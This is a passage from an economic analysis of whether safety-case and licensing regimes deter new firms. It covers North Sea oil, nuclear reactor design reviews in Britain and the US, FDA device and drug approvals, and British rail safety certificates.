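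Uncertainty about costs doesn't necessarily protect established firms on its own. Schmalensee models a market of many small firms that must spend money before they learn what it will cost them to operate. The more of that money they cannot recover, the higher the price has to be before anyone enters, so customers pay for the failed attempts. But if the established firms merged and tried to raise the price further, new firms would enter and bring it back down. This result depends on there being no economies of scale, so it doesn't carry over to a market with room for only four firms.

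If lenders regard a newcomer as riskier, it pays more interest on the money it borrows to cover a one-off cost. At 15 per cent interest, the £2.5 million safety case is equivalent to about £399,000 a year, which is £145,000 more than at 8 per cent. But the newcomer also has to finance the plant, and for a £300 million plant the same difference in interest rates adds about £17 million a year. Expensive borrowing may well keep newcomers out of heavy industry, but the safety case would be a very small part of the reason. It may still be harder to finance than equipment of the same value, since a lender can seize and sell a rig but would get little for a half-finished safety case.

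### When the safety case is a small part of the cost

The worked example quadruples the fixed cost, which a safety case would rarely do in an industry with expensive plants. If a plant costs £500 million and its safety case £10 million, the safety case raises the cost of entry by 2 per cent. Because n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F, it falls by only about 1 per cent.

A small increase in the fixed cost, F, usually doesn't change the number of firms, because there can't be a fraction of a firm. In the worked example, the market supports nine firms at any F between about 83 and 100. If F is 90, a 2 per cent increase still leaves nine firms, but if F is 99, only eight can cover their costs after the increase. If F is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a 2 per cent increase removes a firm in roughly one market in ten. If the safety case raises F by half, as an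 authorisation might for a small drone business, the market supports only seven firms.

The direct cost of a regulation can understate how much the cost of entry rises, as the American cement industry shows. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required an extra environmental certification for new plants. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) reports industry estimates that this certification cost $5 million to $10 million. Ryan's own estimates imply that a plant producing 1.5 million tons a year costs about $350 million, so certification added 1.4 to 2.9 per cent. Yet Ryan estimates that the average sunk cost of entry rose by 22 per cent, or about $41 million.

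The two figures measure different things. Ryan inferred the cost of entry from firms' behavior, using a model of their expected profits. His estimate can therefore include delay and legal risk, which an engineer's estimate of certification costs would leave out. It can also include anything else that discouraged new cement plants after 1990 and was not in the model. The gap between the figures is a reason to consider costs other than the price of the document, but it does not establish that certification caused the whole increase.

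Oil producers, unlike cement producers, sell on a world market. A small North Sea company's output has almost no effect on the price of oil, so if it stays out, the remaining companies can't charge more. Each field must still earn enough to cover its safety case. If a company clears £20 a barrel before paying for a £10 million safety case, it needs 500,000 barrels to cover that cost. A field with 20 million barrels could easily do so, at 50 pence a barrel, but a very small field might not, whether its owner was new or established. The duty would then reduce the number of fields that companies develop, with little effect on competition.

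### Why more firms are not always better

A fall in the number of firms, which we have so far treated as a loss, is not always one. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, prove that free entry can bring in too many firms when each has to pay a fixed cost. This happens because a new firm counts all its sales as a gain, even though some would otherwise have gone to its rivals, an effect they call business stealing.

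With F at 100 in the worked example, the ninth firm sells 10 units. The other eight cut their combined output by almost 9, so customers get only about one extra unit. That extra output is worth about 12 more than it costs to produce, but the ninth firm spends 100 to enter. The firm breaks even, while the economy is worse off by about 88.

Using the same model of demand and costs, Mankiw and Whinston find that seven firms enter when three would be best, 13 when five would be best, and 26 when eight would be best. As the number of firms rises, the loss falls from 7.8 per cent of the largest possible gain from the market in the first case to 3.8 per cent in the last. In our example, nine firms enter when four would be best, and the loss is 7 per cent.

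The result depends on several conditions:

- The firms sell the same product. If a newcomer offers something different, customers gain from the variety and the newcomer doesn't collect all of that gain, so too few firms may enter.
- The firms can influence the price. If they simply accept the market price, as small oil producers do, free entry brings in the right number.
- Newcomers take sales from existing firms. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, confirm that too few firms enter if a newcomer instead increases its rivals' business.

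Even when the conditions hold, the market can end up one firm short of the best number, because a fraction of a firm can't enter. The harm can be large if the missing firm would have been a monopolist's only competitor.

Mankiw and Whinston suggest that a government could improve matters with an entry tax, such as a licence fee. A safety case also discourages entry, but the firm spends most of the money on engineers' and managers' time, so the government can't spend it on something else. The table compares the possibilities in our example, leaving out any benefit from safer operation. Consumers' gain is the most that customers would have paid minus what they did pay.

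| | Firms | Consumers' gain | Firms' profits | Government revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 100, no duty | 9 | 4,050 | 0 | 0 | 4,050 |
| Licence fee of 300 for every firm | 4 | 3,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 4,400 |
| Safety case costing 300 for every firm | 4 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Safety case costing 300, four existing firms exempt | 4 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 4,400 |

The licence fee and the safety case both leave four firms, which is the best number when each firm's real cost of entry is 100. The fee raises the total by 350, but the safety case lowers it by 850 because four firms each spend another 300. The excess-entry result therefore can't justify the expense of a safety case. In this example, a safety case requirement would be worthwhile only if it prevented harm worth more than 850 a year.

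The exemption produces the same total as the licence fee, because the cost deters newcomers and nobody pays it. But the four existing firms collect the 1,200 that would have gone to the government, and their plants get none of the safety benefit.

Consumers lose 850 in all three cases. Schmalensee notes that American competition policy judges a market by what consumers gain, whereas economists usually also count firms' profits. By the consumer standard, the drop from nine firms to four is a loss, no matter how wasteful the other five firms' entry was.

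## Expertise, and the cost of being first with a new design

A company that can afford a safety case still has to find people who can prepare one. Risk analysts estimate how often a gas leak would ignite and how many people it would kill. They rely on engineers who know the plant and can tell them, for instance, that the crew usually leaves a certain valve open. Managers have to understand the work well enough to challenge both groups, because they decide what to do about the results.

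The engineering alone covers many subjects. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) lists the British offshore regulator's assessment guides, which cover diving, corrosion, pipelines, wells, fire and explosion, among other topics. One of the regulator's specialists may ask how the company sized its relief valves, and another may ask for an analysis of the electrical load. The company needs someone who can answer each of them.

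### Hiring analysts or employing them

Most of the duty holders in HSE's 1995 evaluation contracted out their quantitative risk assessment (QRA). Many later relied less on contractors, partly because in-house specialists were more likely to understand how the company used QRA and would still be there to answer questions after finishing the report. The researchers expected companies to do more of the work themselves in the first round of resubmissions.

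A company with steady work can keep such people, but a company with one site usually can't. Suppose, with invented figures, that each platform's safety case takes an analyst a month every year, plus six months every fifth year, when the company reviews the whole case. That is 11 months of work per platform over five years. A company with ten platforms has 110 months of work, enough to keep two analysts busy almost all the time. If each analyst costs £150,000 a year, the company pays £150,000 per platform over the five years.

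A company with one platform would pay £750,000 to employ an analyst for the same period, and the analyst would have nothing to do for more than four-fifths of it. The company would do better to hire a consultant for the 11 months of work, which would cost £275,000 even at £25,000 a month, twice the employee's rate. The small company would then be £25,000 a year worse off than the large one, which is very little compared with the cost of running a platform.

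The larger problem for a company that buys its analysis comes after the consultant leaves. If the analysis assumes that someone will close a certain valve within a minute of an alarm, and the company cuts the night shift three years later, somebody has to remember the assumption and realise that it is now doubtful. In HSE's evaluation, some managers found it hard to accept QRA results that conflicted with their own technical knowledge and experience. Either the managers or the analysts could have been wrong, and a company that buys its analysis may have nobody who can find out which.

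A small company can reduce this risk by employing one experienced engineer to question its consultants and by hiring the same consultants each time. An offshore licence holder can also appoint another company as operator, and that company then becomes the duty holder. Established firms are therefore not the only ones with access to this scarce expertise, though they find it easier to keep.

Large companies also risk buying a safety case they don't understand. Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy, describe safety cases of more than 800 pages that are of little use to anyone except regulators and safety professionals. They ask whether producing and maintaining these documents makes platforms safer or mainly gives consultants and others well-paid work.

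### Learning what a regulator will accept

Newcomers' difficulties are clearer in nuclear power than in offshore oil, because newcomers to nuclear power often bring a new design as well as a new company. In Britain the holder of a nuclear site licence must produce and maintain a safety case for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Established licence holders can base their methods on earlier cases that ONR approved. Brookes-Mann (2017) explains in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases* that newer licence holders generally have to interpret ONR's published guidance, and can't be sure that their methods are acceptable until they have submitted the case. He compares this to taking a driving test after only reading the Highway Code.

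Experience in other countries only partly solves the problem, because the advantage of past approvals belongs to companies the regulator already knows. Even a large foreign company can lack it. EDF, AREVA and Westinghouse had plenty of experience with reactors but very little with ONR when they brought their designs to Britain. ONR objected that the control systems in EDF and AREVA's EPR were too similar to one another, even though the calculated risk of failure met the numerical criteria. It also objected to a safety argument for Westinghouse's AP1000 that relied on certain joints leaking before they broke.

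A newcomer can hire people who have worked on approved safety cases, if it can find them. Britain's nuclear sector employs almost 100,000 people but is losing experience faster than it replaces it, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, a 2026 summary of a discussion among about 30 senior people from hazardous industries and their regulators.

### NuScale's first design review

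NuScale Power is an American company that designed a small reactor in which cooling water circulates without pumps. American nuclear rules are more prescriptive than British ones, and the application is not a safety case in the British sense, but the company still had to assemble evidence and persuade a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It went through these steps:

1. NuScale discussed the design with the NRC for eight years before applying.
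2. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017.
3. NRC staff wrote a preliminary evaluation and sent NuScale questions, finishing this phase in April 2018.
4. The staff revised the evaluation, an advisory committee examined it, and NuScale and the staff worked through the remaining problems. The staff issued the final version in August 2020.
5. The NRC certified the design in January 2023.

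Even then nobody could build the reactor without applying for a licence or permit for a specific site.

NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour developing the information for its application. The NRC's fees were much smaller. The American nuclear industry's trade association, NEI (2018), reported that NuScale had paid $12 million before applying and expected to pay $55 million to $65 million for the review. If the $500 million excludes those fees, the fees would be roughly an eighth of the total.

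Only part of the $500 million was a cost of regulation. NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) explains that most of an $800 million estimate for another reactor project was for developing and testing the design, though some people had taken the whole sum to be the cost of an NRC licence. NuScale would have needed much of its testing anyway, since few customers would buy an untested reactor. The extra cost of satisfying the NRC is between the fees and the total, and probably well above the fees, because NuScale also had to document its work in a form that the NRC could check. The application package included over two million pages of supporting material, according to Fortune (2023).

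The expense is a problem for a new company because it comes before any sales. The certified plant has up to 12 reactor modules, so $570 million comes to about $48 million a module if the company sells one full-size plant, and less than $5 million a module if it sells ten. A designer with many likely customers can treat the first review as an investment, but a company that isn't sure of a single order has to find investors or a government willing to accept the risk.

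NuScale had both. Fluor, a large engineering company, backed it, and the federal government has provided more than $575 million to design and license its plant, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power's Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design*. That sum also covers work after the first application, so we can't subtract it from the $500 million. NuScale's success shows that a new company can get a new design through the NRC, but we can't infer much from it about whether one could without such help.

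### Britain's Generic Design Assessment

In 2007 ONR's predecessor and the Environment Agency began using Generic Design Assessment (GDA) to examine reactor designs before anyone had detailed plans for a site. GDA has three steps of increasing detail and takes around four years, according to *New nuclear power stations* (2022). A company that wants to build the reactor must then obtain a site licence and environmental permits.

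ONR (2022) gives its own costs for the four completed assessments:

| Design | Designer | Year completed | Cost to ONR |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | EDF and AREVA | 2012 | £31.0 million |
| AP1000 | Westinghouse | 2017 | £34.5 million |
| UK ABWR | Hitachi-GE | 2017 | £34.0 million |
| UK HPR1000 | CGN, EDF and GNI | 2022 | £41.9 million |

ONR has charged designers an average of about £35 million for each completed reactor assessment. The figures exclude the Environment Agency's costs and the designers' spending on their own staff and analysis. They were still ONR's latest in October 2025, according to its *GDA and licensing* (2025).

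None of these designers was a small company. That fits the complaint that the cost of assessment keeps small companies out, but we would expect large companies to dominate even if assessment were free, because building a large reactor costs billions of pounds. Two other designs entered the first round in 2007, but their designers withdrew them part-way through.

British and American regulators divide the work between themselves and companies differently. For reactors already in operation, the NRC appears to charge for eight times as many inspectors per reactor as ONR does. EDF's British operating company attributes the difference to prescriptive regulation, under which the regulator does more of the analysis and the company less. A newcomer with money but few specialists might find the American system easier, because its fees would pay for some of the expertise. The cost of design reviews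 differs by much less than eightfold, though. An average American review would cost about $57 million at 2024 rates.

### What a second applicant avoids

That $57 million is based on NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), which lists the hours staff spent on past reviews. The table prices those hours at the 2024 rate of $317 each.

| | Design certification | Combined licence for a site |
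|---|---|---|
| Average staff hours | 179,395 | 89,261 |
| Lowest and highest | 108,000 to 257,104 | 44,269 to 178,160 |
| Average cost of staff time | $56.9 million | $28.3 million |
| Average cost of contractors | Not available | $5.0 million |

A combined licence allows a company to build and operate a plant. A company that had to pay for both reviews would be charged about $90 million on average. A second company that ordered the same certified design would pay about $33 million and avoid most of the design work. Actual charges vary widely, and these averages exclude charges for discussions before the application.

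The best British example is Sizewell C, a planned power station that uses the same EPR design as Hinkley Point C. ONR granted it a site licence in 2024–25 without assessing the generic design again. The original £31 million, divided between the two stations, comes to £15.5 million each.

But the second applicant is the designer's customer. A competitor with a different reactor still has to pay for its own review, while the first designer can recover some of its costs in the price of each reactor it sells. Design approval therefore helps new operators enter the market but gives established designers an advantage over new designers. Stigler would probably not call this a barrier to entry, since the first designer also paid for a review.

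The first designer of an unusual reactor may pay more than those who follow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Unlocking Nuclear Innovation through NRC Fee Reform* (2023) argues that early applicants in effect subsidise the NRC to develop procedures and train staff, which later helps other companies. NuScale's review is an example. Its reactor doesn't depend on safety-grade electrical power, so staff could not review the electrical chapter in the usual way until they had settled several other chapters. After the review, NRC staff recommended in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) that a small team from several disciplines examine each new design as a whole. Later designers will benefit from that change without having paid for the review that led to it.

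NuScale benefited too. In July 2023 the NRC accepted its application for a more powerful version of the reactor, and finished the review about 22 months later, ahead of schedule and under budget, according to World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval*. The first review took about 41 months from acceptance to the final safety report. The NRC already knew much of the design, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from better procedures.

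### What companies told NERA

Companies rarely criticise their regulator in public, so a study that ONR commissioned from the economics consultancy NERA is especially useful. Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) interviewed inspectors and senior staff at regulated companies for *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*. They considered ONR an impressive safety regulator. The reactor designers agreed that assessing a design once, before anyone applies for a site, was a sound way to reduce costs.

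The designers' strongest concern was that a supposedly non-prescriptive process had become prescriptive in practice, with rules that depended on the experience, interests and personal opinions of individual inspectors. NERA thought GDA was especially prone to this because the designers were new to ONR and had not had time to build trust. Inspectors also knew nothing about the cost of their requirements beyond ONR's own fees, and NERA concluded that excessive costs were inevitable, though it did not try to estimate them.

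After the Fukushima accident in 2011, ONR asked EDF's subsidiary NNB to show that the EPR did not need a filtered vent, which would release pressure from the containment building in a severe accident. The dispute lasted three years. NNB had to analyse sequences of events with a probability of one in a billion a year or less, which it considered excessive, and some specialist inspectors insisted to the end that the vent was necessary. Once NNB submitted its safety case, ONR took only about three months to assess it. EDF could afford the years of argument before that, but a small company with one design might have run out of money.

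The company building the first EPR also said it had about 300 meetings a year with ONR, typically with ten people at each. That adds up to about 3,000 attendances a year, plus preparation and travel. The company thought there were too many meetings, though another person told NERA that the company had wanted frequent contact to avoid delays.

NERA also found that ONR's fees seemed likely to make at least some small companies stop designing packages for transporting radioactive materials outside the nuclear power industry. This is one of the few direct signs of a regulator's charges reducing the number of small firms in a market, but it is not strong evidence because NERA spoke to only a few such companies.

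ONR (2018) made the same objection in its reply, saying that some of NERA's conclusions, particularly about transport, were too strong for such small samples. It also said it already understood the major economic effects of its decisions and used rough cost estimates to decide whether to press for improvements. It still accepted all five of NERA's recommendations, including one to learn more about the costs it imposed.

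### Reforms since 2024

The American reforms began with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which created a reduced hourly fee for companies seeking to license advanced reactors. The NRC began applying it in October 2025. Every 10 per cent off the hourly rate would save a company about $5.7 million on an average design review. Companies still pay the full rate for reviews unrelated to their qualifying applications, and the reduction doesn't lower a designer's own spending, which was by far the larger part of the cost for NuScale. In May 2025 President Trump also ordered changes to the NRC, including an 18-month limit on reviewing new reactor applications, according to Utility Dive.

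NuScale won its second design approval that month, but NuScale, its development partner or another company would still have to apply for a licence to build. At least one other new company has gone further. In December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power a permit to build a test reactor called Hermes. The permit shows that the old system was not closed to new companies, but it is not evidence that the reforms worked, because it came before them. Sizewell C's licence is weaker evidence about newcomers, because EDF helped to develop the project.

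In Britain, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce examined the system in 2025. ONR told the taskforce that new entrants could benefit significantly from a framework, shared by several agencies, that clearly set out the process for building a new plant. The resulting Nuclear Regulatory Review, published that November, found that the nuclear sector put paperwork ahead of safety and was very reluctant to accept new ideas, according to the Hazards Forum. The Prime Minister criticised the sector for caring more about process than results, and wanted the government's wider industrial strategy to reflect the review's lessons.

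ONR has published guidance for new entrants and offers designers voluntary discussions before GDA. In its 2025/26 annual report, ONR says that from 2026/27 a stronger leadership structure will help it deliver the priorities arising from the review. A GDA takes around four years, so no designer can yet have completed a whole one under the changes.

### Does the expense make companies more competent?

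Defenders of safety cases can accept nearly everything above and still reject the complaint. They would say that a company that cannot explain its hazards should not operate, and that the regime exists to keep it out. On this view, a small company that can't afford the expertise is like an airline that can't afford pilots. Brookes-Mann sees some merit in ONR's refusal to prescribe a method, because companies then have to understand their own safety arguments instead of ticking boxes.

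NuScale's first review provides some support for this. When the company applied, it had not finished the required piping design or completed the necessary tests of a valve in the emergency cooling system. Tests during the review led to many design changes, which took both sides a lot of unplanned time. NRC staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues. One was whether boron, which absorbs neutrons, could move around in the cooling water during an emergency and allow the nuclear reaction to restart, and NuScale would have needed to know that even without a regulator.

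British reviews have also turned up real problems. NERA heard that ONR had found issues other countries' regulators had missed, and that designers had then dealt with them worldwide.

But some of the work on NuScale's design did less for safety. NRC staff acknowledged that reviewers did not always know how much the part they were examining mattered to overall risk, and that this contributed to excessive effort in some areas. NuScale complained that, without a proper appeal process, the burden had steadily increased from one applicant to the next, whether or not the new demands had safety merit. The NRC declined to create a new process, pointing out that applicants could already take disagreements to senior managers or the commissioners.

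The competence argument applies only to costs that a company incurs in learning about its hazards or proving that it already understands them. It does not cover the cost of inconsistent decisions by inspectors. Participants in the Hazards Forum's discussion complained that different inspectors, assessing the same installation at different times, reach different conclusions. They also said that people increasingly understand ALARP to mean as low as the regulator will permit. A company that redoes its analysis because a new inspector prefers another method learns nothing about its hazards, and its plant is no safer.

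The complaint comes from one discussion, and the summary gives no examples or count of such cases. Some differences between inspectors may also be justified. ALARP depends largely on good practice, which changes as engineers learn from accidents, so an inspector in 2012 had good reason to ask new questions about a reactor after Fukushima. But the reactor designers made much the same complaint to NERA ten years earlier, which makes it harder to dismiss.

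EDF's dispute over the vent suggests that inconsistency affects established companies too, but it is probably worse for newcomers. A company that has submitted ten cases can show an inspector what ONR has accepted before, and its staff can often tell a legal requirement from a personal preference. A newcomer with one application may treat every request as a requirement. It also has more to lose from an argument. NERA found that the regulator's power over their business strongly discouraged even established companies from challenging it. ONR replied that companies could raise disputes with senior staff, request a formal review of a decision or make a complaint, and it promised to publicise these options better.

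Brookes-Mann suggests an approved code of practice for nuclear safety cases and expects newcomers to benefit most from it. The code would explain how to compile and present a case, so newcomers would not have to learn ONR's expectations by trial and error. They would still need qualified and experienced staff to use it.

A code that also specified the equipment could be worse for newcomers than inconsistent inspectors. ONR already expects safety features to use proven designs and materials. Risktec's *Innovation versus Regulation* gives the example of a reactor that runs at unusually high temperatures. Producing enough evidence for a better steel could be prohibitively expensive, so its designer may choose an inferior one that an existing engineering code covers, a choice that a company selling an established design doesn't face.

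## Waiting for acceptance, and who grants it

A company with platforms in production earns money while the regulator examines the safety case for its next one. A new company has nothing to sell until the review ends, but still has to pay its staff, rent and lenders. How much this protects established firms depends on how long reviews take and whether newcomers wait longer.

### What a year's wait costs

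A newcomer that spends £1 million a month during a 12-month review would spend £12 million before earning anything, or £12.8 million with interest at 15 per cent. The regulator's fee is far smaller. The largest charge among HSE's offshore examples, £369,000 for the novel production vessel, equals about 11 days of the newcomer's spending.

An established company opening a similar facility waits just as long and loses the same sales. But it can probably find other work for some of the engineers and managers it has hired, and it can pay the rest out of its earnings. If half of the £1 million a month goes on people and equipment it can use elsewhere, its 12-month wait costs £6 million. It also gains from a rival's wait. If the newcomer would reduce its profits by £2 million a month, the newcomer's 12-month review is worth £24 million to it, even if the established company did nothing to prolong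 the review.

The newcomer may also run out of money before the review ends. If it has £10 million, which would last ten months, it would survive a nine-month review but not a 12-month one. If the review is equally likely to take six months or 18, the average is still 12, but the newcomer has to raise £18 million to be sure of lasting. Carpenter (2004) makes the general point in *Protection without Capture* that an established company can absorb a delay that might ruin a start-up.

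These figures apply to a company that has nothing left to do but wait. If a platform takes three years to build and HSE needs six months to assess its safety case, the assessment can take place during construction without delaying production. Waiting is a bigger problem when the product is ready before the review starts, as it may be for a drone operator or the maker of a medical device. Such a company can save money by hiring late, but a regulator may want to see that the people named in the safety case have been hired.

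Long reviews can discourage established companies too. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, found about one fewer drug in development in categories where past reviews had taken three months longer. The diseases with slow reviews may also have been the hardest to treat, so the delay may not have caused the whole difference. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that a longer assessment also leaves less time to sell a product under patent, because the patent's term starts when the inventor files for it. Europe can extend patents on medicines to make up for this, but not patents on devices. These delays hurt new and established developers alike, though the owner of an existing product still benefits if fewer rivals appear.

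### The first company with a new type of device

Some of the best evidence on who waits longest comes from American medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a safety case in the British sense, but it must approve a high-risk device before the maker can sell it. To get approval, the maker must submit evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually including clinical trials.

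Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, studied 847 devices submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007 and later approved. The FDA had sorted them into 249 product codes, each for devices with a similar design and purpose, such as silicone breast implants. Stern compared the first device approved in each code with the next one whose maker applied after that approval. The comparison adjusted for the year, the medical specialty, priority reviews and differences between companies, including how many approvals each already had.

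The first company waited 7.2 months longer, which Stern gives as 34 per cent. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the journal version of the study, repeats both figures. The 34 per cent is an unconverted figure from a model of the logarithm of waiting time, and is about 40 per cent as an ordinary percentage. At £1 million a month, the extra wait would cost £7.2 million.

Only the first company to apply with a new type of device clearly faced a longer wait, whether it was new or established. A new company that brought out the third or fourth device of a type did not wait significantly longer than those that came after it. The delay was therefore associated with new products rather than new companies. It was also partly offset, since pioneers were the only approved supplier for an average of 3.8 years.

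One of the two explanations Stern considered is that the FDA needs time to understand an unfamiliar technology. But being first in a code doesn't always mean the technology is new. The FDA sometimes gives a new code to a variation on a device it already knows, as it did in 1997 for some implantable defibrillators, which use electrical pulses to correct dangerous heart rhythms. Among heart devices, being first in a code added about seven months even after Stern allowed for whether the technology was new. New technology itself had no measurable effect, but that estimate has a margin of error of about 11 months either way, so a large effect is still possible.

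The other explanation is that neither side knows what a good application looks like. In 2008, the FDA published its criteria for drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medication. By then companies had applied for approval of five stents and the FDA had approved four. Stern examined four such guidance documents covering nine types of heart device, and found that approvals afterwards took about six months (41 per cent) less than those of similar devices without guidance.

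This may be too high. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 because slow applications from later years would be missing from the data. The guidance documents date from 2008 to 2010, so the data on applications that followed them probably leave out the slow ones too, and cover only 15 applications. It is still plausible that clear criteria save time, but for stents they came too late to help the pioneers.

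Small companies were less common among pioneers than among followers. Depending on how Stern defined them, small private companies made 7 to 17 per cent of the heart devices that were first in their code and 14 to 23 per cent of the followers. The difference is weakly significant on two of the three definitions and not significant on the third. Small companies may have avoided going first because of the wait, or they may have lacked the money to develop a new type of device.

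The pioneers' disadvantage may also have shrunk. *Market competition among manufacturers of novel high-risk therapeutic devices*, by Rathi, Johnston and colleagues, covers 40 types of device that the FDA first approved between 2001 and 2018 and that later faced competition. Median review time did not differ significantly between the first device of a type and the next two. But the FDA had expedited 45 per cent of the first devices and only 12 per cent of the later ones, so pioneers might have waited longer without expedited review. The study is small and did not adjust for other differences between devices. Even so, we shouldn't assume that a pioneer today would wait seven months longer.

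### Why a regulator may favour firms it knows

Evidence on companies rather than products has to come from drugs. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000. Unlike most earlier studies, it included drugs that the FDA had not approved. Leaving those out hides much of small companies' disadvantage, because about a quarter of their drugs never won approval.

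Within 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40 per cent of the drugs from companies with the highest sales, but only 15 per cent of those from small companies. A company's record of submissions explained part of this gap. Reviews were about three months shorter for companies with six more previous submissions. The researchers attributed 30 to 55 per cent of the large companies' advantage to the FDA's familiarity with them.

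Such an advantage does not seem to come mainly from capture, a common explanation in which established firms influence the regulator and use it against their competitors. If it did, we would expect the politically strongest companies to do best. But foreign companies, which cannot contribute directly to American election campaigns, received approvals about two months sooner than American ones. Older companies waited longer than younger ones, and spending on lobbying had no consistent effect. The lobbying test is the weakest of these, because it used 1997 and 1998 figures to represent a company's influence as far back as 1979.

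Carpenter offers an alternative in which the regulator is neutral. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, a later recall won't repair the agency's reputation, so the agency has good reason to wait for more evidence. It needs less evidence about a company whose earlier drugs it has examined.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the FDA wants 16 units of evidence before it approves a drug, and each month of review provides one. It already has 4 units from an established company's past drugs, but for a newcomer it has only 1, from its general knowledge of the industry. It will approve the established company's drug after 12 months and the newcomer's after 15. The standard is the same for both, and the drugs may be equally safe, but the newcomer pays for three more months of review.

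In Carpenter's model, a well-known company can keep its advantage even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average, because the regulator knows what to expect from it. The regulator's trust can therefore be reasonable and still lead to mistakes. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* finds in a related model that when companies test their products only briefly, wrong approvals are more likely for large firms and wrong rejections are more likely for small ones. The pattern reverses when testing takes a long time.

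The drug data do not prove that the FDA was learning about the companies, because experienced companies may simply write better applications. Carpenter and colleagues think the FDA's learning matters more, partly because the effect of past submissions was stronger for companies that had merged. A merger leaves the company's regulatory staff in place but gives the FDA a new organisation to assess. They accept that this evidence is not conclusive. The distinction matters to a newcomer because it can hire people who have written successful applications but can't so easily gain a regulator's confidence in its own work.

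The effect of past submissions fell by half after a 1992 law reformed drug reviews, so the size of the advantage from familiarity can change. These results leave out companies that gave up before applying, which could make small companies' disadvantage look smaller than it was.

Being first did not delay a drug's approval as it did a device's. When Stern repeated part of Carpenter's work with 693 approved drugs, each later place in the order of entry for a disease added about 2 per cent to the wait. Patients without a treatment press the FDA hard for the first one, and drug trials follow a more settled pattern than device trials. A safety case for an unusual installation seems more like the device example, since the regulator may have no established way to assess it.

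### When Railtrack judged the train operators

Britain once let a company with a commercial interest in the outcome decide whether to accept train operators' safety cases. When the government privatised the railways in the 1990s, Railtrack took over the track and signals, and separate companies ran the trains. Under the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994, Railtrack had to accept a train operator's safety case, while the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepted Railtrack's.

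This made some sense, because Railtrack was well placed to judge how a new service would affect the rest of the network. But Railtrack also charged operators for using its track. An operator arguing with it over money or delays still needed its acceptance to run any trains.

Railtrack didn't run trains, so it was not strictly a competitor, and it could earn more by letting more companies use its track. The conflict of interest is greater where one group owns both the track and the largest train company, as in Germany and France. If the network company in such a group could refuse a newcomer's safety case, it could protect its sister company's ticket sales.

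In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. New regulations the following year made HSE, instead of Railtrack, responsible for accepting operators' safety cases. The main concern was that a commercial company should not make such safety decisions, so the change is not evidence that Railtrack had kept newcomers out.

Operators still had to comply with the network company's safety case. Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, objected when the government proposed to drop this rule, according to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006). The government dropped it anyway, because a 2004 European directive required train and network companies to cooperate as equals.

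### From safety cases to certificates

The 2006 regulations replaced safety cases on the main line with safety certificates. A train company still had to convince the regulator that it had an adequate safety management system, but several of the rules changed:

| | Safety case | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No expiry date, but a review every three years | Up to five years |
| Important changes | HSE had to agree first | The company notified the regulator |
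| Withdrawal by the regulator | No provision | Possible |
| Yearly external audit | Required | Not required |

The government wanted railway inspectors to spend less time assessing documents and more time checking what companies did. It also had to carry out the European directive, which was meant to help train companies work across borders. Part A of the certificate covered the company's management system and was valid throughout the European Union. Part B covered its arrangements for one country's network, so a company needed a separate Part B for each country where it wanted to run trains.

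A newcomer's certificate could be less secure. The regulator could revoke a certificate that a company had not used within a year, which might happen if its trains were delivered late.

The Department for Transport estimated that over ten years a typical existing operator would spend £52,000 to £92,000 on the new system and save £42,000 to £133,000 on three-yearly reviews. The net result would range from a saving of £81,000 to a cost of £50,000, excluding savings on audits. These figures are for companies that already had a safety case to adapt, and a new company would have to pay more. In its assessment, the government expected no harm to competition, but its cost estimates assumed that no new main-line train company would start in those ten years, so the assessment provides very little evidence about the cost of entry.

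Some small operators preferred the regulator's approval to arranging their own checks. For new vehicles and equipment that created significant new risks, the 2006 regulations replaced approval by government inspectors with checks by a competent person appointed by the railway. Heritage railways, which run historic trains at low speed, had mostly been exempt from the inspectors' fees and opposed the change. The larger ones could probably use their own staff, but smaller ones would have to hire outside experts at commercial rates. They couldn't easily borrow an expert from a larger railway either, because the insurance might cost too much for occasional work.

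Under Part B, a company still had to deal with a different regulator in every country. The European Commission proposed another reform in 2013, arguing that long and costly national procedures were holding back new rail companies. A 2016 directive replaced the two parts with a single certificate, which the EU Agency for Railways began issuing in 2019. A company operating in several countries applies to the agency, while one that stays in a single country can choose its national regulator. National regulators still check compliance with their own countries' rules, so the reform reduced the number of applications more than the number of regulators involved. The agency has four months to decide once it has all the information it needs, which an inexperienced company may take longer to provide.

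### Matching the remedy to the cause

Suppose newcomers to an industry wait 15 months for acceptance and established companies wait 12. The right response depends on why.

If reviews are slow for everyone, the regulator can hire more staff, publish its criteria or start its assessment while the company is still building. It could also exempt products it understands well. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* links this kind of change to more entry by device makers. Cutting every review by six months would save our newcomer £6 million and the established company £3 million, but the newcomer would still wait three months longer than the established company.

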